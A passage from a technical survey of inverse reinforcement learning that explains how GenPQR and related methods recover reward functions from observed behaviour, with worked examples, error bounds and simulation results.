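*Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (Uchibe and Doya, 2020) uses a learning agent's own transitions as the baseline and updates them as the agent improves. Its second classifier also takes the action as an input, and the paper shows that the earlier method is a special case. In simulated control tasks, the new method needed fewer interactions with the environment than the alternatives tested. *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial One-Class Classification* (Kishikawa and Arai, 2021) combines Uchibe's method with a technique for recognising a single class of examples. *Model-Based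 Imitation Learning Using Entropy Regularization of Model and Policy* (Uchibe, 2022) adds a learned model of the environment.

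## How is the reward computed once the policy is known?

An analyst who has estimated the log-policy u and chosen the weights μ and target g still has to find the shaping function c from the recorded transitions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reduces this to ordinary regression. Its procedure, GenPQR (short for "generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward"), has three steps:

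1. Estimate u by classification or, for continuous actions, by density estimation.
2. Solve this equation for Q:

   Q(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q(s′,b) | s,a ]

3. Subtract the μ-weighted average of Q in each state and add the target:

   r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s)

In shorthand, Q = u − g + γPμQ and r = Q − μQ + g.

This Q is not the agent's own Q-function from the soft Bellman equation, written Q* from here on. It is the discounted total that somebody would collect by taking action a, following μ ever after, and receiving u − g as the reward. The shaping function c is the value of following μ when the reward is g − u, so c = −μQ. Substituting the equation for Q into the formula for r gives

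r = u − g + γPμQ − μQ + g = u + c − γPc

which is a compatible reward. Averaging the formula in step 3 with the weights μ gives g, whatever Q is. The recovered reward therefore satisfies the normalisation exactly even if the estimate of Q is poor. Any error in Q that is the same for all actions in a state also cancels.

The equation for c has the same solution but is harder to estimate from records. Estimating it requires next states that follow actions picked by μ, but the agent picked the recorded actions. In the two-state example with "move" as the anchor, only a fifth of the records from x show what happens after moving. The equation for Q conditions on the action the agent took, so every record is usable. The weights μ matter only at the next state, where the analyst can calculate the average without observing another action.

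### Why the equation is linear

Without this shortcut, an analyst would have to search for the reward. For each candidate r, they would solve

V(s) = log Σ_b exp( r(s,b) + γ E[V(s′) | s,b] )

then compare the resulting policy with the observed one and adjust r. The unknown values appear inside exponentials and a logarithm, so the equation is nonlinear, and every new candidate requires solving it again.

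The observed policy makes the log-sum-exp unnecessary. In the softmax model, u(s,b) = Q*(s,b) − V(s) for every action b. The analyst can therefore write V(s) as Q*(s,b) − u(s,b) for any one action, or average over actions:

V = μQ* − μu

In state x of the example, the agent stays with probability 0.8, so V(x) = Q*(x, stay) + 0.223. The equation is now linear in the unknowns. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) traces this substitution to the economists Hotz and Miller (1993).

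The only remaining nonlinearity is in the logarithm of the policy, which the analyst calculates before setting up the equation. Rawat and Rust explain a similar contrast in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the value of the best policy satisfies an equation containing a maximum, while the value of a fixed policy satisfies a linear system.

With finitely many states and known transitions, the analyst can solve the linear system directly. Rust's 90 mileage intervals give 90 equations for c, which a computer solves almost instantly. But the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states require about a thousand times as much. Continuous states require an approximation.

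### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation approximates the solution by repeated regression. It starts from Q⁽⁰⁾ = 0. In round k, the analyst does the following:

1. For each recorded transition (s, a, s′), calculate the target

   y = û(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(s′,b)

2. Regress y on the state and action. The fitted function is Q⁽ᵏ⁾.

Each recorded next state is one random draw from the transition law. The regression averages over these draws, so the analyst doesn't need a model of the transitions. Any regression method will work. A neural network doesn't need to finish training in each round, because a few gradient steps can be enough.

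The two-state example is small enough to do by hand. Let "stay" be the anchor, with g = 0. Staying in x leads back to x, so the equation there is

Q(x, stay) = −0.223 + 0.5 Q(x, stay)

and Q(x, stay) = −0.446. Likewise, Q(y, stay) = −0.693/0.5 = −1.386. Moving from x leads to y, where μ stays, so Q(x, move) = −1.609 + 0.5 × (−1.386) = −2.303. Moving from y gives −0.693 + 0.5 × (−0.446) = −0.916. Subtracting the value of staying in each state gives the rewards for moving, −1.856 in x and 0.470 in y.

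Fitted Q-evaluation approaches these numbers round by round. The table assumes that each regression is exact.

| Round | Q(x, stay) | Q(x, move) | Q(y, stay) | Q(y, move) | r(x, move) | r(y, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −1.386 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.335 | −1.956 | −1.040 | −0.805 | −1.621 | 0.235 |
| 3 | −0.391 | −2.129 | −1.213 | −0.861 | −1.739 | 0.353 |
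| solution | −0.446 | −2.303 | −1.386 | −0.916 | −1.856 | 0.470 |

After one round, the rewards are those of an agent who ignores the future. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that the agent in y is indifferent between staying and moving. Each additional round takes one more future step into account and, in this example, halves the remaining error.

#### How many rounds?

Each round multiplies the largest possible error in Q by γ. Reducing it to 1 percent of its initial size takes 44 rounds when γ = 0.9 and about 46,000 when γ = 0.9999, the monthly discount factor in Rust's bus study.

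The reward can converge much sooner than Q, because errors shared by all actions in a state cancel. Zurcher's decisions are an extreme case. If replacement is the anchor, somebody following μ puts in a new engine every month, so the starting mileage no longer matters after the first replacement. From the second round on, the remaining error in Q is the same for every state and action. With exact averages, the reward is correct after two rounds, while Q would need tens of thousands. In the two-state example, staying never erases the difference between x and y, so the rewards converge no faster than Q.

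A common check on convergence is the Bellman residual, the gap between the two sides of the equation for Q. The residual can be small even when Q is far off. If Q is too high by 5 everywhere and γ = 0.99, the residual is only 0.05. Rawat and Rust point out the same problem in forward models and describe a remedy by Nguyen (2025), which subtracts the residual at one reference state from the residuals at all the others. The check then depends on the shape of the values and not on their overall level, which an analyst recovering a reward can also ignore because step 3 removes it.

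#### Alternatives

The analyst can replace fitted Q-evaluation with another method of evaluating a fixed policy, such as temporal-difference learning, which adjusts Q slightly after each transition. The policy estimate can also come from any source, such as an adversarial method. If another method has already produced a reward under one normalisation, the analyst can take the policy it implies and run steps 2 and 3 with a different μ and g.

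An appendix to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also gives an equivalent equation for v(s,a), the expected value of the next state:

v(s,a) = E[ Σ_b μ(b|s′) ( g(s′) + γ v(s′,b) − u(s′,b) ) | s,a ]

The reward is then u + c − γv, where c = μ(g + γv − u). The regression learns only the future part, and the log-policy at the current action enters the reward directly. This could help if the log-policy jumps sharply, for instance at a dose of zero, because a smooth regression would blur the jump. But noise in the policy estimate also enters the reward directly.

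An analyst may want a few interpretable coefficients instead of a whole reward function. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to define these as the coefficients of the best linear fit to the normalised reward. In Rust's model, if the reward for replacing an engine is set to zero, the reward for keeping it is the replacement cost RC minus the operating cost at its current mileage. If operating cost rises linearly with mileage, the intercept of the fit is RC and the slope is minus the operating cost per mile.

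### Large and continuous action sets

With an anchor, the average over next actions has a single term, Q(s′, anchor), however many actions there are. With equal weights on 10,000 products, it has 10,000 terms for every record in every round. The analyst can instead draw a few actions b₁, …, b_M from μ in the next state and use their mean:

y = û(s,a) − g(s) + (γ/M) Σ_m Q⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(s′, b_m)

The same target works for continuous actions. In step 1, the analyst estimates a log-density with respect to the reference measure λ. The sums over actions become integrals, which the analyst can approximate on a grid or by random draws.

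So few draws are enough because the equation is linear. Suppose that μ is uniform and the next-state values are 0 for half of the actions and 4 for the other half. Their average is 2, and a single random draw also gives 2 on average. The regression smooths out the sampling noise along with the randomness of the next state. With a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the average exponential is 3.33, but estimating it from one draw per record would give 2 on average, no matter how many records there were.

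Step 3 contains another average over μ, and no regression follows it to smooth out the noise. If Q has a standard deviation of 1 across actions drawn from μ, an average over 100 draws has a typical error of 0.1. Using the same draws for every action in a state gives them all the same error, so it doesn't affect comparisons between those actions.

Sampling from μ adds no information about actions that the agent avoids. When a driver's anchor is spread over a narrow range of angles, the regression uses all the records, but a flexible model still learns the values in that range mainly from records in or near it. If the driver rarely steers at those angles, the values there depend on how the model extrapolates.

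### DeepPQR, the anchor-only predecessor

GenPQR extends a method called DeepPQR, from Geng and colleagues. DeepPQR requires an anchor action with a known reward and recovers the agent's own Q-function, Q*. After estimating the policy, it takes three steps:

1. Keep only the records in which the agent took the anchor. By repeated regression on the state, find the function h that satisfies

   h(s) = g(s) + γ E[ h(s′) − log π(anchor|s′) | s, anchor ]

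This h(s) is the agent's Q-value for the anchor, and the expression inside the expectation is V(s′).
2. Use the log-odds to get the Q-values of the other actions: Q*(s,a) = h(s) + log π(a|s) − log π(anchor|s).
3. Now using all the records, regress h(s′) − log π(anchor|s′) on the state and action. Subtract γ times the fitted value from Q*(s,a) to get the reward.

In the two-state example with "stay" as the anchor, h is 0.223 in x and 0.693 in y. The Q-value of moving from x is 0.223 + log(0.2/0.8) = −1.163. V(y) is 1.386, and subtracting half of it from the Q-value gives a reward of −1.856, as before.

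If the analyst calculates a separate average for every state-action pair, DeepPQR and GenPQR with an anchor give the same rewards because they use the same records in equivalent equations.

DeepPQR and GenPQR differ when a regression model generalises from some state-action pairs to others. DeepPQR learns h from anchor records alone. GenPQR fits one function Q(s,a) to all the records, so data on other actions can improve its estimate for the anchor. In the experiments below, GenPQR's neural network sums a state term shared by all actions and a term for the particular action. GenPQR also computes the reward directly from Q, so it doesn't need DeepPQR's final regression.

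How much this sharing helps must depend on how similar the actions are. Replacing an engine leads to a very different state from keeping the old one, so records of maintenance would help little in predicting what follows a replacement.

Large action sets are a problem for DeepPQR because they can leave few anchor records. If an agent uses all actions equally often, 25,000 records contain 5,000 anchor records when there are five actions, 625 when there are 40, and only two or three when the actions are a company's 10,000 products. Even 625 records are sparse when there are several continuous state variables.

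#### Tests of DeepPQR

Geng and colleagues tested DeepPQR on 50,000 steps of simulated behaviour with a nonlinear reward and γ = 0.9. It recovered the reward more accurately than three alternatives: a maximum-entropy method, an adversarial method that assumes the reward depends only on the state, and a method that assumes a linear reward. So that every method could use the anchor, they subtracted each one's estimated anchor reward. Errors grew with the number of state variables. DeepPQR's estimates of Q* were also poor early in training, which they attribute to summing the outputs of three neural networks.

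They also applied it to the decisions of 11 airlines about which of 1,770 city-pair markets to enter, with staying out as the zero-reward anchor. The five markets with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. The estimated reward predicted entry decisions better than the linear method did. These results are plausible, but nobody knows the airlines' true rewards, so we can't check how accurate the estimates were.

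When Geng and colleagues raised the number of non-stop competitors in each market from five to nine, most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely to, which looks wrong. They suspect that an unobserved factor distorted the estimate. Perhaps some markets attract both American and its competitors for reasons missing from the data. If so, a better regression wouldn't remove the problem.

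### GenPQR against DeepPQR

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the methods in an environment adapted from the DeepPQR simulation. States have five continuous dimensions, γ is 0.9, and the anchor's true reward is zero. Each action has its own deterministic effect on the state, but an agent that leaves the permitted region restarts at a random point inside it. The agent follows the softmax model with τ = 1, and each trajectory lasts ten steps.

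There were five actions. Both methods used the same policy estimate, from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and neural networks for the later steps. The table shows the mean squared error of the recovered reward and its correlation with the true reward, averaged over 100 random seeds.

| Trajectories | Anchor records | Error, DeepPQR | Error, GenPQR | Correlation, DeepPQR | Correlation, GenPQR |
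|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The anchor action made up 16 percent of the records in the first two rows and 25 percent in the last. GenPQR's advantage is large when anchor records are scarce and nearly disappears when there are thousands of them. This would fit with the advantage coming from its use of the other actions' records. GenPQR also took about 30 percent less computing time in all three settings.

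The simulation that compared behavioural cloning with the adversarial policy estimate also shows how much steps 2 and 3 contribute. With the adversarial estimate, using the log-policy as the reward gave an error of 3.40 and a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.63 and 0.72 for GenPQR. The log-policy is also compatible with the behaviour, but it is far from the compatible reward that assigns zero to the anchor.

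Boosted trees may have done so much worse than the neural network in that simulation partly because they ran for only four rounds, while the network ran for eight. At γ = 0.9, up to 66 percent of the initial error in Q can remain after four rounds and up to 43 percent after eight. Some of that error cancels in step 3, and the restarts at random points should help, but the comparison doesn't show that trees are worse when both methods run to convergence.

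#### From 5 to 40 actions

In the test most relevant to large action sets, the number of actions rose from 5 to 10, 20 and 40 while the number of trajectories stayed at 2,500, and the number of anchor records fell from about 6,400 to 800. At 40 actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 with either a behavioural-cloning or an adversarial policy estimate.

With five actions, DeepPQR had only 311 anchor records in the smallest data set and still reached an error of 2.60. With 40 actions, it did worse despite having more than twice as many, so scarce anchor records can't fully explain its failure. The policy estimate probably contributes, because DeepPQR needs the anchor's log-probability at every next state, including states where the agent almost never takes the anchor. GenPQR's targets use log-probabilities only for actions the agent took, and the regression then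 smooths them. This test can't separate the two causes because the number of actions and the number of anchor records changed together.

These experiments use at most 40 actions, and none has continuous actions. There appear to be no later tests of GenPQR with more actions or with continuous ones. The claim that it works for thousands of products or for a steering angle therefore rests on theory. For a steering angle, the log-density would have to come from one of the continuous models, whose errors can be much harder to detect than those of a classifier with 40 outputs.

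The simulated agent also obeys the softmax model, its discount factor is known, and the anchor's reward is correct. The tests therefore measure how well the methods estimate a reward when their assumptions hold. With a real driver or shopper, an error in the anchor's reward would affect both methods.

### Adding outcome data

The last experiment replaces the anchor with a target g estimated from a separate sample of outcomes, and uses the agent's own policy as the weights (μ = π). It has 20 actions and 2,500 trajectories of behaviour. For comparison, it also runs GenPQR with the zero-reward anchor and no outcome data.

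| Method | Outcome trajectories | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPQR | none | 2.253 |
| GenPQR, anchor | none | 0.443 |
| GenPQR, outcomes | 100 | 0.452 |
| GenPQR, outcomes | 500 | 0.259 |
| GenPQR, outcomes | 2,500 | 0.217 |
| GenPQR, outcomes | 5,000 | 0.210 |

These errors weight each action by how often the agent takes it. With 100 outcome trajectories, the measured target was about as good as the anchor. With 5,000, the error was less than half as large, and it was lower than the anchor's in all 100 seeds. The anchor's target was exact, since that action really earned zero, so the improvement probably comes from the weights. The agent's own policy favours actions with many records, whereas the anchor was one action in 20.

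DeepPQR's final regression doesn't force the anchor's reward to be exactly zero. Correcting this afterwards reduced the method's error by only 3.5 percent.

Doubling the outcome sample from 2,500 to 5,000 trajectories hardly reduced the error, so most of what remained must have come from other sources. When GenPQR was given the true policy and the true g and estimated only Q, its error fell to 0.097. The estimate of g was already accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.114, which suggests that the policy estimate accounted for much of the difference. In this case, an analyst would probably gain more from extra data on the agent's choices than from extra outcome data.

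## How large is the error, and how does it grow with the action set?

In a simulation, the analyst knows the true reward and can measure the error directly. With real data, they have to rely on mathematical bounds. A bound holds in every environment that meets its assumptions, but it may greatly overstate the error in a particular one.

### The bound for GenPQR

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* measures error as a root mean square over the states and actions in the data, so actions the agent rarely takes contribute little to it. With 100 equally likely actions, the overall error can be 0.1 even when one action in every state has an error of 1.

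The theorem is

error in r ≤ √M × [ e_Q + (1 + γ√C/(1 − γ)) × e_u ]

- e_u is the policy error, meaning the error in the estimated log-policy.
- e_Q is the error that the regressions add. It compares the fitted Q with the one that an exact calculation would give for the same estimated log-policy.
- The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error in the log-policy recurs at every future step. A constant error of 1 has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ).
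- M is the largest value of μ(a|s)/π(a|s). It is large if the normalisation puts a lot of weight on an action that the agent seldom takes.
- C measures coverage, and is M times two ratios for states. Let d_μ be the long-run distribution of states for somebody who follows μ. One ratio is the most by which d_μ exceeds the distribution of states in the data, and the other is the most by which the distribution of recorded next states exceeds d_μ.

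The theorem takes μ, g and γ as known, so any error in the target g comes on top.

A second theorem splits e_Q for fitted Q-evaluation into the error from stopping after finitely many rounds, the sampling error in each regression, and any misfit from a regression model that cannot represent the next round's target. More data don't remove the misfit. The earlier analysis of DeepPQR assumed no misfit and a policy estimate that was accurate at every state and action. The new theorem requires only that the policy estimate have a small average error, which is closer to what training a classifier achieves.

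### Why the bound holds

The proof has three steps.

1. GenPQR subtracts the μ-weighted average of Q in each state, so the error in the reward is D − μD, where D is the total error in Q. An error on an action with a large μ and a small π affects all the other rewards in the state while counting for little in D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this growth to the square root of Σ_a μ(a|s)²/π(a|s), which is at most √M.
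2. D is the sum of the regression error and the effect of using the wrong log-policy. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so the proof can bound the two parts separately.
3. Let Δu be the error in the log-policy and ΔQ its effect on the exact solution. Subtracting the two equations for Q gives ΔQ = Δu + γPμΔQ. If states follow d_μ and actions follow μ, averaging over the next step can't increase a root mean square, so ΔQ is at most 1/(1 − γ) times as large as Δu. The data follow a different distribution, and converting between the two costs the factor √C.

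The two-state example shows how large these factors are. The agent spends five sevenths of its time in x, and γ is 0.5. Someone who always moves spends half the time in each state, so the two state ratios are 1.75 and 1.43. The last column gives the total factor that multiplies the policy error.

| Normalisation | M | C | Factor on e_u |
|---|---|---|---|
| anchor "move" | 5 | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| equal weights | 2.5 | 6.25 | 5.5 |
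| anchor "stay" | 2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| weights π | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Rust's bus data violate the theorem's coverage assumption. When replacement is the anchor, someone who follows μ never has a worn engine, but the data contain many worn engines. The second state ratio is therefore infinite, and the theorem gives no bound.

A small change to the proof fixes this. ΔQ can be written as the series Δu + γPμΔu + γ²(Pμ)²Δu + …, as the paper already does for the regression errors. The data then need to cover only what someone would reach by starting from a recorded transition and following μ, and under Rust's model they do. But M is still very large. At Rust's estimates, the odds of keeping a new engine are about 17,000 to 1, so √M is about 130 with only two actions.

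### One hundred equally likely actions

Suppose an agent takes each of 100 actions equally often in every state, and γ = 0.9. Setting both state ratios to 1 isolates the effect of the actions.

| | Anchor | Weights π |
|---|---|---|
| M | 100 | 1 |
| Factor on e_Q | 10 | 1 |
| Factor on e_u | 910 | 10 |

M appears in the bound twice, in front of the bracket and inside C. With an anchor, the regression error can therefore grow by a factor of 10, and the discounted part of the policy error by a factor of 100.

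The factor of 10 can occur. If Q is wrong by 1 for the anchor and right for every other action, its root-mean-square error is 0.1, but 99 of the 100 rewards are wrong by 1. If the errors are independent and equally large for all actions, subtracting the anchor's error multiplies the root-mean-square error by only about √2. An anchor makes every reward depend on the estimate for one action, which does little harm if that estimate is about as accurate as the others.

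This helps to explain why GenPQR did much better in simulations than its bound implies. If actions are equally likely, going from 5 to 40 actions raises M eightfold, so the bound on the discounted part of the squared error grows 64-fold. But GenPQR's mean squared error stayed below 0.5 throughout.

M can also overstate the effect of a single rare action. Suppose one of the 100 actions has probability 0.0001 and the others are equally likely. With equal weights, M is 100, but the sum Σμ²/π from the first step of the proof is only 1.98. Using this sum in place of M reduces the first factor from 10 to 1.4.

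Using the agent's own policy as the weights gives the smallest factors, but it changes which reward the analyst estimates. An analyst who set the average reward under that policy to zero just to get a smaller bound would get a precise estimate of a reward that may not be the agent's.

### The smallest action probability

Guarantees for classifiers usually limit the KL divergence between the true and estimated policies, while recovering the reward requires accurate log-probabilities. GenPQR's theory converts one into the other with

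e_u ≤ √(2/p) × √KL

where p is a lower bound on every action's probability under both policies. With 100 actions, p can't exceed 1/100, so the factor is at least √200, or about 14, whichever μ the analyst chooses. With 10,000 actions it is at least 141.

Belomestny and colleagues prove a better inequality, in which log(1/p) + 2 replaces 2/p. The factor falls from 14 to 2.6 for 100 equally likely actions and from 141 to 3.3 for 10,000. Their inequality requires only that the estimated probability is at least p times the true one. GenPQR's assumptions already imply this, so its bound could use the smaller factor directly.

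In a problem with one state, 10,000 records and 100 equally likely actions, estimating the action probabilities by counting gives a KL divergence of about 0.005. From this, GenPQR's conversion gives a bound of 1.0 on the error in the log-policy, and the better inequality gives 0.18. The actual error is about 0.10, because each action occurs about 100 times.

If the number of records stays the same but there are 1,000 equally likely actions, the actual error rises to 0.32. The error grows with the square root of the number of actions because each action has fewer records. A better normalisation can't prevent this, since the analyst estimates the log-policy before μ enters the calculation. Normalisation can only stop the reward from depending heavily on an action that the agent rarely takes. To reduce the error in the log-policy, the analyst needs more records or a model that shares information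 across actions.

#### Nearly deterministic agents

A low temperature makes p tiny even with few actions. If two Q-values differ by 2 and τ = 0.2, the agent takes the worse action about once in 22,000 decisions. The factor √(2/p) is then 210, compared with 3.5 for the better inequality.

The data may not reveal the rare action's reward even though the factor is smaller. A sample of 10,000 visits probably doesn't contain that action, and the error measure gives it little weight. If the rare action is the anchor, M is about 22,000, and every other reward in the state depends on a log-probability that the analyst can barely estimate. Using the usual action as the anchor brings M close to 1 in that state and leaves only the rare action's reward uncertain.

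### Continuous actions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives no error bound for continuous actions, but the three steps of its proof still work with integrals in place of sums, as long as the density of μ is at most M times that of π. A point anchor violates this condition. Spreading the anchor over a narrow range satisfies it, but M grows as the range narrows. If a driver's steering angle is uniformly distributed over 60 degrees, a one-degree range gives M = 60 and √M = 7.7. Narrowing the range to a tenth of a degree gives M = 600 and √M = 24.5, and the discounted part of the policy error can grow by a further factor of 10.

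Cutting the angle into finer and finer bins makes √(2/p) grow without limit, because the probability of each bin goes to zero. The inequality from Belomestny and colleagues avoids this problem because its proof uses only the ratio of the estimated and true policies. If the estimated density is always at least a hundredth of the true one, the factor is 2.6 for any number of action dimensions. A complete bound would still have to show how quickly a particular density model, such as a normalising flow, approaches the agent's policy as the data grow.

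### The least-squares reward

Belomestny and colleagues study finite action sets and the compatible reward with the smallest mean square. Their main bound has no coverage ratio and no factor 1/(1 − γ). The reward is an orthogonal projection of the log-policy, which removes the part that shaping can explain. Such a projection can't make an error larger, so the error in the reward is at most the error in the log-policy.

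This result assumes the analyst can compute the projection exactly, which requires knowing the transition law and the agent's long-run distribution. For an estimator that uses only records, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 when γ = 0.9. The bound also includes errors from approximating the transition law with a limited set of functions.

The data in this analysis are N neighbouring records from one long trajectory. If the agent's situation takes t steps to become nearly independent of where it started, the records are worth roughly N/t independent ones. Suppose there are d state variables and the agent's Q-function for each action has k bounded derivatives. For τ = 1, and apart from constants and logarithms, the squared error of the exact least-squares reward is at most

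(|A| t/N)^(2k/(2k + d))

Ten times as many actions therefore require about ten times as many records for the same error. The error falls slowly as records are added when there are many state variables. With d = 5 and k = 2, the exponent is 4/9, and halving the root-mean-square error takes about 23 times as many records.

A lower bound with the same dependence on |A|/N shows that no estimator can do much better in the worst case, even if the analyst knows the shaping function. The proof constructs agents whose preferences between two actions differ slightly in small regions of the state space. Each record contains only one action, so when there are many actions, few records help to detect any one of these differences.

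This lower bound applies to a reward with a fixed shaping function and doesn't formally cover the least-squares reward. But shaping has only one free number per state, so it can't cancel separate errors in 100 actions. The lower bound also allows the actions' Q-functions to be unrelated, so it doesn't rule out faster learning when similar actions have similar values.

### Linear rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid the dependence on the number of actions by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and distance from the lane centre. The analyst estimates the d weights from n independent trajectories, and actions may be continuous.

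They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n. If the dynamics are deterministic and the linear model is correct, the squared error is about τd/n, apart from logarithmic factors, whether the agent has ten actions or a continuum. A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate. Earlier bounds on the excess in the loss that such methods minimise fell only as 1/√n, so making the bound ten times smaller required 100 times as many trajectories, rather than ten times as many.

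The theorem measures each error in the weights by how strongly it would affect behaviour, rather than requiring the data to cover all states. If fuel use and distance almost always rise together, the data may determine their combined effect well but their separate weights badly. The error can be ten times as large along a direction in the weights where the loss has a curvature of 0.01 as along one where the curvature is 1. The theorem also assumes that every change in the weights would alter behaviour, so no combination of the features can be a shaping term.

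If the linear model is wrong, the estimate converges to the best-fitting weights. The error can still depend on the number of actions through the features, because giving each of 100 products its own weight makes d about 100. Randomness in the environment can also raise the error, since it affects the average features along whole trajectories that the method compares. The method also needs a model or simulator of the environment to find the policy for each candidate reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments.

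### Confidence intervals

An analyst often wants one number, such as the average reward of a treatment or the value of a new policy, with a margin of error. The obvious way to estimate it is to plug the fitted log-policy and Q-function into its formula. But flexible models smooth the data, and the resulting bias can be larger than the sampling noise. A confidence interval that ignores this bias will then miss the true value too often.

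van der Laan and colleagues estimate this bias from the data and subtract it. Consider a single state in which the analyst wants the log-probability of an action whose true probability is 0.02. A model fitted to half of the data estimates 0.025, so its logarithm is 0.223 too high. The correction is the action's frequency in the other half divided by 0.025, minus 1. With plenty of data this is 0.02/0.025 − 1 = −0.2, and the remaining error is only 0.023, about half the square of the original error.

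In a problem with several steps, the correction also includes the Bellman error r̂ + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s,a) at each recorded transition. Each error is weighted by the ratio of how often the policy of interest reaches that state and action to how often the agent did. In large samples, the corrected estimate is approximately normal, with the smallest variance possible without further assumptions.

This requires the error in the log-policy to fall faster than n^(−1/4). The worst-case rate for smooth Q-functions is that fast only if k > d/2, so two derivatives are not enough with five state variables.

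In a one-state problem with n records, the smallest possible standard error for the log-probability of an action with probability p is √((1 − p)/(pn)). With 10,000 records, the 95 percent interval is ±0.20 for p = 0.01 and ±0.62 for p = 0.001. Rare actions have little effect on the average error across all actions, but an analyst can't avoid this uncertainty when estimating the reward of a particular rare action or using one as the anchor.

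van der Laan and colleagues tested their method in simulations with two state variables and four actions. They used the log-policy as the reward and estimated the value of a fixed policy and the value that an agent would obtain by re-optimising under changed conditions. Each row of the table summarises 300 simulated data sets.

| Target | Trajectories | Bias, plug-in | Bias, corrected | Coverage of 95% interval |
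|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| re-optimising agent | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| re-optimising agent | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| re-optimising agent | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

The correction reduced the bias in every row, and with 10,000 trajectories the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. These simulations don't test intervals for normalised rewards or large action sets. The theory covers only finite action sets in which every probability stays above a fixed minimum.

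The same paper does report intervals for normalised rewards, estimated from real data on 731 illnesses among American workers, who decided each day whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The anchor action, whose reward was set to zero, was going to work without seeing a doctor. At the start of an illness, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor was 0.18 when γ = 0.9 (95 percent interval −0.08 to 0.43) and 0.86 when γ = 0.99 (0.35 to 1.37). Changing γ moved the estimate by more than either margin of error. This can happen because the intervals account for sampling error but take the discount factor and the anchor's reward as given.

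## How do methods that fit the reward directly handle the sum over actions?

GenPQR estimates the policy first and computes the reward from it. Most other methods start from a candidate reward r_θ with adjustable parameters θ, and change θ until the recorded actions become as likely as possible. The log-likelihood of one recorded action is

log π_θ(a|s) = Q_θ(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(Q_θ(s,b))

The sum over actions, or partition function, includes the many actions that the agent never took, and each new candidate reward requires planning again to find the Q-values. Some methods score whole trajectories instead, so their partition function sums over every possible trajectory. With 40 actions and ten steps, there are about 10¹⁶ action sequences.

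An analyst can also minimise the amount by which the best entropy-regularised total that any policy could collect under r_θ exceeds the total reward along the recorded trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this min-max objective has the same solutions as maximum likelihood when data are unlimited, and also with limited data if transitions are deterministic. Otherwise the two objectives differ by the sum of V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s,a], which measures how lucky the recorded next states were. This term makes the likelihood non-convex in general, so a search can get stuck at a poor solution. The min-max objective is convex in the reward, but it still requires planning, as maximum likelihood does.

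### Planning again for every candidate

Rust's 1987 estimator, the nested fixed-point algorithm, solves the full planning problem. An outer loop adjusts θ to raise the likelihood. For each candidate θ, an inner loop applies the soft Bellman equation until the Q-values converge.

Each sweep of the inner loop updates every state-action pair. Rust's model has 90 mileage intervals and two actions, so each sweep updates 180 numbers. With five state variables cut into 20 levels each and 40 actions, each sweep updates 128 million, and a continuous action must itself be divided into a grid. The inner loop also requires the transition law.

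The algorithm returns the best-fitting reward that its formula allows. Rust's formula left no room for shaping, but a neural network would leave plenty.

Kang describes two later versions. Su and Judd (2012) removed the nesting by treating the values as extra unknowns and the Bellman equation as a constraint. Zeng and colleagues (2023) kept the nesting but used a learned transition model and a penalty on high values for actions outside the data.

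### Replacing the sum with one observed probability

Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided the inner loop by replacing the sum over actions with one estimated probability, the same substitution that GenPQR uses. With a zero-reward anchor, this leads to the linear equation for the shaping function c, which the analyst can solve by simulation. The simulation takes the anchor at every step, draws next states from an estimated transition model and adds up the discounted values of −log π(anchor|s) over the states s it visits. In the two-state example with "stay" as the anchor, a simulation that starts in x stays there forever and adds 0.223 per step before discounting, so c(x) is the discounted total, 0.446.

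The number of actions no longer matters much, as long as the anchor's probability is well estimated. The transition model is the weak point, because it needs far more data as the number of state variables grows. An anchor such as replacing an engine, which resets the mileage, makes long simulations unnecessary.

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) used recorded next states instead of a transition model, and DeepPQR and GenPQR take the same approach with repeated regressions. These regressions can diverge. Suppose a model with a single weight w gives one state the value w and another the value 2w, all rewards are zero, and every record goes from the first state to the second. Each round then multiplies w by 2γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a nonzero w grows by 80 percent per round however many such records there are, even though w = 0 fits them perfectly.

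### Approximating the integral near the demonstration

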